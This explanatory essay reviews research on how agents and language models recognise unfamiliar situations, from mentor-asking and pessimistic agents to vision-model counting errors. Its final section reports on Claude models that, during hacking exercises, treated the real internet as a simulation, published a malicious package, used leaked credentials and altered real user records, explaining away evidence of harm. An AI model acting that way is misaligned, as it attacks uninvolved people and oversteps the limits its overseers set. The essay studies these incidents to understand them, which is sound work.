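Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested an agent that could ask for help in the video game CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward of 10 if it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent could succeed by going right and ignoring the coin. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the expert and chose the action whenever the first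 agent asked for help.

The researchers first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results with all five measures of uncertainty. But the agent rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

The researchers then tried a novelty detector, Deep-SVDD, on either the game's images or the agent's features. It did better than the measures of uncertainty, but even with the agent's features, they found no link between a coin in the middle of the level and a request for help. Asking at random steps worked about as well as the detector and clearly better than those measures. The researchers suspect that random requests brought in the expert earlier in the level, before the agent could pass the coin. When this agent asked at random, it followed the expert's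 advice, unlike the car in the example above.

To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. One received the game's image and the other received the agent's features.

| Information given to the program | Requests when the coin was present | Requests when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The game's image | 11.4% | 0% |
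| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The program that used the features tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from how one program behaved. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the features would be a more direct test. The program that used the features also did far better than every method that lacked access to the test levels. The features therefore contained useful information about when to ask, but finding it took training on those levels.

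### Declining to act

If no mentor is available, an agent can decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that either follows an existing policy, which risks a loss of any size, or abstains for a reward of zero. They measure unfamiliarity as the distance from a central point where the policy is known to work, and assume a limit on how fast the reward changes with distance.

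Two results concern how cautious such an agent should be. An agent that always acts on its first input, however strange, can have infinite expected regret. But if every input is far from the centre, no agent can guarantee that its average regret approaches zero. Acting may be disastrous, but an agent that abstains may give up a reward at every step, because it never learns what would have happened if it had acted.

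Abstaining doesn't solve the problem of lost differences, because the agent still acts if its representation places a dangerous new input near the centre. The assumption about rewards rules this case out, as local generalization did for the car.

### Answering only when all explanations agree

An agent can judge familiarity without measuring distance. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) proposed a type of learning in which the learner may reply "I don't know" a limited number of times, and observes the outcome each time it does. Every other answer must be accurate to within a chosen margin. A single inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and the learner must keep the probability of failure below a chosen limit.

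In one example, a bar has one regular who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner keeps every pair that fits the observations so far. If all the remaining pairs give the same prediction, it outputs that prediction. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", observes what happens, and rules out at least one pair, so it can output "I don't know" at most 89 times. Memorising the outcome for each group could take 1,024 observations.

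Here, a situation is unfamiliar if the remaining hypotheses make different predictions about it. The learner can confidently and correctly predict the behaviour of a group that has never met before, but only if the correct hypothesis is in the class from the start. Suppose a stranger walks in and starts a fight. The learner's input lists only the regulars, and every remaining hypothesis may predict a quiet evening. To output "I don't know", the learner would need both an input that includes the stranger and hypotheses in which strangers start fights.

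A learned representation can cause an error even when the original class of hypotheses is correct. In another of the paper's examples, three numbers describe each road segment, and the segment's cost is a weighted sum of them. Suppose the weights are 1, 2 and 5, but the learner doesn't know this. Once it observes that segment (1, 1, 1) costs 8 and segment (1, 0, 0) costs 1, it can subtract to find that (0, 1, 1) costs 7. It can't work out the cost of (0, 0, 1), so it outputs "I don't know".

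Now suppose the representation drops the third number. The segment (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0), which has a cost of 0 under every possible set of weights. The hypotheses all agree, so the learner answers 0, although the true cost is 5. Dropping the number removed the disagreement that would have led the learner to ask for help.

Li, Littman and Walsh left open the problem of how to handle cases where the correct hypothesis is outside the class. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the requirement that the learner can represent its environment without error, though learning can then be much slower. Allowing small errors doesn't help much with the car. If it has to use the same estimate of how safe it is to keep driving for both s′ and s*, and the true values are 0.999 and 0.2, the estimate must be wrong by about 0.4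 or more for at least one of them.

### Pessimism about what has never happened

A more cautious agent could assume the worst about anything it has not done before. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines such an agent mathematically. The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, which are programs that predict observations and rewards from the full history of interaction. It gives each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. At each step, it selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

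The agent sometimes lets a mentor act instead. To decide when, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring approaches zero.

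Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. A "doom" model makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, the two models fit the evidence equally well, so the doom model never loses probability relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the doom model into account. Any plan that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

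If w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of the doom model divided by w, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w).

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires β to be 99.99995%. Nobody has to describe E in advance, but a program must be able to recognise it from the history within the computation limits that define the agent's set of models.

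This agent doesn't need a measure of distance, but its set of world-models must include the true one. Cohen and Hutter make the set enormous to meet this requirement, which generally makes the calculations intractable. A practical version would therefore need a smaller set of models and probably a learned summary of the history.

Such a summary would bring back the original problem. Suppose the car's history contains only its network's features, which are the same for a person walking into the road and an object beside the road. No program that reads this history can recognise the event "drives on towards a person". The closest event it can recognise is "drives on past an object", which has happened thousands of times without harm, so the evidence has already ruled out the corresponding doom model. The theorem could still be true of this car, but it would protect only against events that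 can be described using the features.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler successor. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its models allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is now a large possible loss. After long experience of good rewards, the agent can gain little from a new scheme but, by its models, could lose a great deal. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below.

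It also hands control to the mentor at random times, for several steps at once. After a million steps, the chance of starting a random handover is 1% per step. If the agent discounts future rewards by 10% per step, each handover lasts about 23 steps, so random handovers alone put the mentor in control about a fifth of the time. This share falls towards zero as the run continues. The mentor acts during these handovers, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent ignores the answers to its random questions when a state looks familiar.

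Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's regret against its best mentor grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), regardless of how many numbers describe a state. But they assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, and they base their agent on an ideal agent that is incomputable.

One way to measure the novelty of a moment is by the length of the shortest program that reads the history and stops at that moment. The shorter the program, the more novel the moment. "Stop when a person first appears in the road" is a fairly short instruction if the history contains camera images. If the history contains only features that merge people with objects, a program could still single out the moment by its step number or by counting earlier objects, but for most moments that takes a longer program. The agent would then have less reason to treat the person's appearance as new, and the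 guarantee that a mentor will be the first to deal with it would be weaker.

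## When do language models mistake the unfamiliar for the familiar?

The agents in these proofs have an explicit rule for when to hand over to a mentor. Nobody writes such a rule for a language model, but companies train chatbots to decline questions they can't answer. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have found part of the mechanism behind these refusals, and it depends heavily on whether the model recognizes a name.

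### Recognizing a name without knowing the facts

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the mechanism with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Only a few of the weights a are above zero for each input, so researchers can often work out what a direction stands for from the texts that activate it. They usually call these directions features, although each is a pattern across many of the numbers in the model's representation.

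Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some directions in the models' representations responded almost exclusively to known names and others to unknown ones, whatever the type of name. One of the "unknown" directions responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", so the model had registered even small changes to famous names.

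Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these directions affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's state. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smallest chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and deleting that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. These are drastic interventions, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own state. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

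Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote a reply such as "I apologize, but I cannot" seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. Features for known names and known answers suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppressed the refusal and the model produced an apology. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the known-name features suppressed the refusal and the model answered "Basketball".

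This resembles Dietterich and Guyer's account of image classifiers, in which an object counts as new because familiar features are missing. It has a similar weakness, because a familiar name can suppress the refusal even if the model doesn't know the answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

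Several of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused to name a paper. Recognition of the name had apparently taken the place of knowledge of the fact. This shortcut is often reasonable, since the training data usually includes facts about people whose names appear in it frequently, but it fails when a question about a familiar name is new.

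The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and most of the successful interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. They also studied only a handful of prompts in one model, which newer models have since replaced.

### Answering the original version

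Models can also miss a change to a familiar subject itself. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar subjects, such as by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked five vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. On the main test, they averaged 17%, and most of their answers would have been correct for the original subject.

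| Subject | Correct answers | Usual but wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Brand logos | 6% | 93% |
| National flags | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | 51% | 49% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22% | 43% |

The average somewhat overstates the models' accuracy because it includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing would score 50% and half of the pictures are unaltered. Without these questions, the average is about 11%. The grids are a useful comparison because the researchers invented them, so the models could not have memorized them. The "usual" answer for a grid was the number of shapes that the surrounding cells suggested, which shows that an expectation can come from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

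Participants who saw the altered animals for two seconds counted the legs correctly 94% of the time. With only a fifth of a second, they were right 50% of the time and gave the usual number of legs 34% of the time, so people also fall back on what they expect when they get only a glimpse.

Asking the models to rely only on what was visible raised their average accuracy by about two percentage points, and asking them to double-check raised it by about three. Vo and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o4-mini with tools to crop and enlarge the picture. It used them on only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was 52%, compared with 25% overall. The model chose when to use the tools, so it may have used them on easier questions. Still, a model that looks more closely only when something seems odd will often not examine a picture that seems familiar.

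Newer models do better but still have the problem. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one altered to show an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models chose the right count from four options for 91.6% of the normal pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones.

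Of the models' wrong answers about altered pictures, 77% were the usual count. The models gave the usual count more often when the researchers had removed a leg or another part (64% to 67% of the time) than when they had added parts (22% to 36%).

Image generators also tend to revert to the familiar when making such pictures. When Vo and colleagues asked one for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 36.4% of generated pictures with altered counts were good enough to use, although some of the rejected pictures were merely unclear or of poor quality.

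#### Medical questions with the usual answer removed

Text-only questions can produce similar errors. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions from a standard medical test with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 questions. The researchers gave six models both versions and asked them to reason step by step.

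Every model did worse on the altered version. Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 92.65% to 83.82%, and most for Llama-3.3-70B, from 80.88% to 42.65%. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that the models rely on familiar answer patterns, and they warn that unusual cases are common in clinics.

However, the altered questions may be harder. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to rule out every other option, while in the original it only has to recognize the best one. The study has no human comparison to show how much this matters. The alteration also left the patient's condition unchanged and removed the remembered answer from the options, so the models could not make the error seen with the five-legged puma. The study is better evidence that models depend on a familiar format than that they overlook a change in the facts.

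### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the most recent large test. It contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The researchers wrote each original question to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants with different names, wording or layout, and kept those that at least one model also failed. They had people try the originals and dropped any that fewer than three out of four solved. The final test has 136 families of four questions each.

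On a single try, the top five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure.

Part of this drop occurs because 16 tries allow more chances for an error than one. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would get through a family without an error only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated on about 11 questions that it got wrong almost every time. Asking it again would not have exposed those errors. Across all 18 models, questions that a model got wrong on all six of its recorded tries accounted for roughly half of the shortfall in consistency.

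Different models also failed on the same questions. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions with the same logic, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and 78 of 108 attempts at it were wrong. The models made only 11 wrong attempts in total on the other three.

The researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 73% to errors in visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, and a second model put the figure at 72%. 8% of the wrong answers came from solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise instead of using the changed detail.

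These percentages are error rates on questions chosen because earlier models failed them, so they don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The 8% also doesn't measure how often models overlook a change to something famous, since most of the questions don't involve one. When a model miscounts something in a picture, the error can look like a failure of perception even if the model's features contained the right count and something later overrode it.

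### Does stated confidence fall?

A user could still catch these errors if the model's confidence fell whenever it gave the usual answer to an unusual question. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three signs of a language model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to its words, the confidence it states when asked, and cues in its behaviour. The probabilities come from a softmax, as a classifier's do. The three signs can disagree, so a result about one doesn't carry over to the others.

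Models' stated confidence gives little warning of their errors in the available tests. Vo and colleagues ran their test five times with o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and asked the models how confident they were in each answer. Their average confidence was 91%, but their accuracy was 18%. The models also gave the same answer across runs about 93% of the time, so checking for consistency would not have helped much. The researchers did not report confidence for the matching unaltered pictures, so it is unclear whether the alterations lowered it.

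*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites similar results for small chat models with 3 to 9 billion weights. When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, the models gave a number close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The spread of the probabilities they assigned to possible next words predicted which answers were correct substantially better than the stated percentages did.

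A model's internal state can also show signs of a likely error that don't appear in its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in a small Gemma model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, even when the model did not refuse. It distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.732, which is useful but far from reliable. The direction was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

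In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. This hedging might give users reason to check more of the errors by Anthropic's models, but it is a useful warning only if the models hedge more often when they are wrong than when they are right. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how often the models hedged when they were right.

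### Did the model's features contain the change?

When a model counts four legs on a five-legged puma, its visual features may never have recorded the fifth leg, as in the image network that represented dogs as cats. Or they may have recorded it, but the model's memory of pumas determined the answer. Better vision would help in the first case, while in the second the model has to make better use of what it already represents. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to look inside the model or change something that affects only one of them.

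Vo and colleagues studied LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model in which a vision encoder turns the picture into features and a language model uses those features to answer. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features to distinguish four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The full model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than chance, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. A classifier trained on the language model's last layer still reached 89.08%, so information about the extra leg was present in that layer but didn't affect the answer.

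This is strong evidence that the features distinguished the two groups, but not that they contained a count of the legs. The five-legged animals came from an image editor, so the classifier could have learned to detect traces of the editing. A test with plain rectangles avoided this problem and also involved no familiar count. The classifier distinguished four rectangles from five with 99.42% accuracy, while the full model reached only 65.52%. The model was therefore poor at using counts even when it had no strong memory of the usual number. Memory may explain why it did even worse on animals.

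Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, traced the count through successive layers of the language model. They used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changed the correct count but not the question. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered correctly for 138 of the unedited pictures, and gave the same answer after the edit for 131 of those.

The researchers trained a classifier at each layer to read the count from the model's state. When the model gave the usual count, the classifier had favoured the true count at some middle layer in 49.8% of cases, and in 62.5% for a larger version of the model. In those cases, the evidence was present before later layers favoured the usual answer. In the other cases, the change may never have reached that part of the model, or the classifier may have failed to find it. Both explanations could therefore be right,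 for different pictures.

A classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, so Zhou and colleagues also tested what affects the answer. While the model processed a normal picture, they took its state at one layer, at the position just before its answer, and replaced it with the state from the edited picture. Swapping states in early and middle layers had almost no effect. The effect rose sharply at layer 27 of 36, during attention, the step that brings in information from other positions in the input.

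Swaps near the end have to work, because the last state determines the answer. The informative result comes from the middle layers, which contained a readable count that hardly influenced the answer. Even the final swap was weak, raising the score of the true count relative to the usual one by only 0.301 on average. That multiplies the odds of the true count over the usual one by e⁰·³⁰¹, or about 1.35. If the usual count was 20 times as likely as the true one before the swap, it would still be about 15 times as likely afterward.

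Changing the instructions can also help distinguish between the explanations, because a warning adds no visual information. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images had unrealistic counts and told them to count only what they saw, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 percentage points. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised it by 3.8 points. So the models probably already had the evidence in at least some cases. But the gains are small, and a warned model may sometimes just guess an unusual number.

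One of Vo and colleagues' experiments suggests the opposite. They gave o4-mini labelled examples of normal and five-legged animals, and a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the animal's usual number of legs fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. The hint had largely stopped the model from relying on memory, but the model still usually miscounted the legs. With labelled examples but no hint, it sometimes doubted the labels, much as Claude Mythos 5 explained away signs that the internet it had reached was real. With the same examples and hint, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose far more, from 10% to 61%, although it could have guessed "five" from the examples.

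In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also gained little on vision from reasoning at length instead of briefly. Its consistent accuracy rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and rule-following. This would make sense if its features lacked many of the visual details, or held them in a form that reasoning in words could not use.

Answering in a different way can help a model avoid the competition with memory. Moondream-2B, a small model, has a counting mode that outputs the position of each object, so it can't simply output a remembered total. Vo and colleagues counted these positions and found that the model was right on 74% of the animals with an extra leg, compared with an average of 2% for the five much larger models. It was right on none of the grids with one odd cell.

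## Why did Claude models treat the real internet as a simulation?

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models treated the real internet as a simulation while under instructions to break into computers, and they harmed real organizations. Anthropic kept records of these runs and later repeated parts of them with small changes, so there is more evidence about what went wrong than for most accidents.

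The runs were capture-the-flag security exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's machines and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic uses such exercises before releasing a model to measure how well it can hack, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which the company Irregular had built, left access open. The prompts also didn't list which systems the models were allowed to attack.

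Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30, 2026, after searching 141,006 runs. On September 9, it published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What it took the systems to be | What it did | How the run ended |
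|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Other competitors' targets on a copy of the internet | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded and changed user records | It lost access, in the run studied most closely |
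| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | Gained administrator access and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |

Most of these models had run out of legitimate ways to finish. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 had attacked its intended target about 1,800 times without finding the flag. The Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software kept the task running. The model tried to give up seven more times.

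### From a false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It said the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were simulated. Their prompts had described the systems as simulated, and security exercises often include realistic details, so such details were not clear evidence that a target was real.

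A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still said the setup had contributed, but also blamed two faults in the models. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, which is interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify one's own actions, and recklessness, which is continuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic based its July conclusion largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. By then it had also questioned copies of the models partway through the runs, edited the evidence they saw to test whether they would act differently, and examined their internal states. It applied these methods in depth only to the first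 three incidents.

### The same evidence without the history

Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its run, in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and took no position on the other 27%.

The 79% and the 1% measure different things. The copies had to answer a direct question about every output, whereas the 1% counts only remarks that Mythos 5 made unprompted during the run. But the outputs on which Mythos 5 took no position can't explain most of the gap, because it called only about 1.5% of the others real.

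The copies also hadn't read the prompt. Being told that every website is fake is a good reason to doubt one that would otherwise look genuine, so even an agent that reasoned perfectly would call fewer outputs real during the run than in isolation. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from bias and how much from trusting the prompt.

The research model provides a fairer comparison because it used about 50,000 tokens to reason about this question. Its evidence was mixed. Some security certificates matched genuine ones exactly, but a well-known public data store was missing, and some replies came back faster than seemed possible over a real connection. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence to be real. During the run, the model judged 31% to be real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous, and took no position on the rest.

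When Anthropic replayed this period of deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was simulated, so the original error was not a fluke. When the replay contained only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model interpreted it correctly and never attacked the targets in front of it. But it always then looked for other targets that might be simulated.

The research model admitted to at least some bias every time Anthropic asked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question described how the model had accepted one kind of result and explained away the other, then asked whether that was biased. Anthropic found that the wording of such questions affects the answers.

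### What Mythos 5 acknowledged as the run went on

Anthropic also paused the record of Mythos 5's run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, around action 70, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package.

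This order of events is hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake. The model was most likely to acknowledge the danger just after it chose the plan, and good evidence of a simulation doesn't explain the later fall, since most of the outputs looked real to its copies. Anthropic infers that the model's own history biased how it read new evidence. However, shortening that history had no consistent effect. The system condensed it twice during the run to save space, and acknowledgments fell to near zero after the first time but rose to about 40% after the second.

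Smaller tests suggest that more than the evidence influenced the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question promised that the answer would be a private note operators wouldn't read. It acknowledged harm in 13% of answers given right after dangerous actions and 17% after other actions, a difference too small to mean much.

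When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2% at most.

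Even an honest estimate of a 5% chance that the environment was real would not have justified the attack. If that estimate is accurate, a model that goes ahead in 20 such situations will attack real people about once. A careful agent would first try to find out more, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its environment was real.

### Realism changed its words more than its actions

If a false belief alone caused the attack, evidence that the system was real should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic tested this by returning Mythos 5 to two points early in its run and adding signs of a real system, such as certificate details, or signs of a fake one.

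When the model was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real system made it more likely to write that the internet might be real, raising the share of runs in which it did so from about 11% to 88%. Yet it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, whichever signs it saw. Earlier, when it was only exploring, it did so in between 74% and 89% of runs, again with no clear dependence on the signs. In one run, the model noted that it seemed to have reached the real software index or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

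Anthropic then asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might in 3% of answers after signs of a fake system, 10% with no added signs and 17% after signs of a real one. The margins of error for the last two figures overlap, so this effect is less certain than the change in the model's reasoning.

A single explicit line had a much larger effect. When an output stated that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulated service, Mythos 5 never continued uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model therefore treated real targets differently once it had no room to doubt that they were real. When it still had room for doubt, it acted as if the possibility of a simulation were enough reason to continue.

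The research model also responded most reliably to a plain statement about whether the situation was real. In the original run, it stopped after recognizing a real company's name, which Anthropic cited in July as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and it never did so if the company's name was made up. When Anthropic inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that the situation was real, the model backed off every time. It never did when the sentence stated that the internet was simulated.

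#### Reminders that wore off

In another test, Anthropic inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task. This restriction applied whether or not the other systems were real.

| Model turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of the model's own activity cut the effect by more than half. Anthropic suspects that a similar momentum shaped how the model interpreted evidence. Anthropic saw the same pattern with the research model and Opus 4.7.

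Anthropic now advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a model believes the claim and then reaches a website, it can conclude that the website is fake. The instruction gives it no reason to think so, and still applies if the test environment turns out to be connected to the internet.

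### Weak signs of doubt inside the model

Mythos 5 might have had doubts about the simulation that it didn't write down. To check, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal state in ordinary sentences. Of 234 actions for which the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, 44 (19%) came with tool descriptions indicating that something was real, although the nearby text raised no such doubt. For instance, while the model wrote about a simulated payment page, the tool described a real one.

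A second tool measures how closely an internal state resembles the states that usually come before a given word. States associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

If these signals are genuine, the model's representation still distinguished real from simulated, and the model lost that distinction at the last of the four stages, its explicit reasoning. But the evidence is weak. The first tool can produce fabricated output, Anthropic gives no control figure to compare with the 19%, and a difference of 3.4 percentage points in hedging words could have many causes.

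The first tool also produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" for 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. Anthropic notes that the model was arguing that its environment was simulated, so the descriptions may simply summarize the text. Anthropic considers all these results inconclusive on their own.

### Opus 4.7 misjudged permission

The exercise's made-up company had nearly the same name as a real one. After failing to find the flag on the intended system, Opus 4.7 came across the real company's website. In its reasoning, the model described the site as a real website with real users, but assumed that it was part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable from the exercise's network.

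Anthropic questioned the model at points during the attack. 89% of the time, the model answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time, it answered that it had authorization. When asked what the system was, it gave the highest average probability, 47%, to a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

Anthropic replayed the moment when the model found the site, adding different kinds of information:

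| Information added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the real site | Runs with changes, attempts to get past a login, or scans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site prohibiting access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made almost none, because the model already represented the company as real. A list of permitted targets in the prompt might therefore have prevented this attack, while a better detector of real systems would not have.

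The model should still have asked whose permission it had. In the replays, it questioned the site's ownership or its own authorization in only 1.5% of its reasoning. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not. These concessions show that the model could reach the right conclusion from the information it had once someone raised the question, but they don't prove that it had known all along, because the question hinted at the answer.

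### How much does the prompt explain?

A false prompt clearly helped start these incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents them mainly as cases of a model believing what it was mistakenly told. The early Opus 4.6 version fits this account fairly well, except that it treated the machines as real ones that belonged to the exercise, and its reasoning never described the environment as simulated.

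But the prompt can't explain why models with the same history behaved differently. Anthropic gave nine models the record of Mythos 5's run up to the point where it committed to its plan, then let each take the next turn. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, the newer Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. However, Opus 5 almost never held back when given the research model's record, so the newer models weren't consistently better. A single turn continuing another model's run is also limited evidence of what a model would do by itself.

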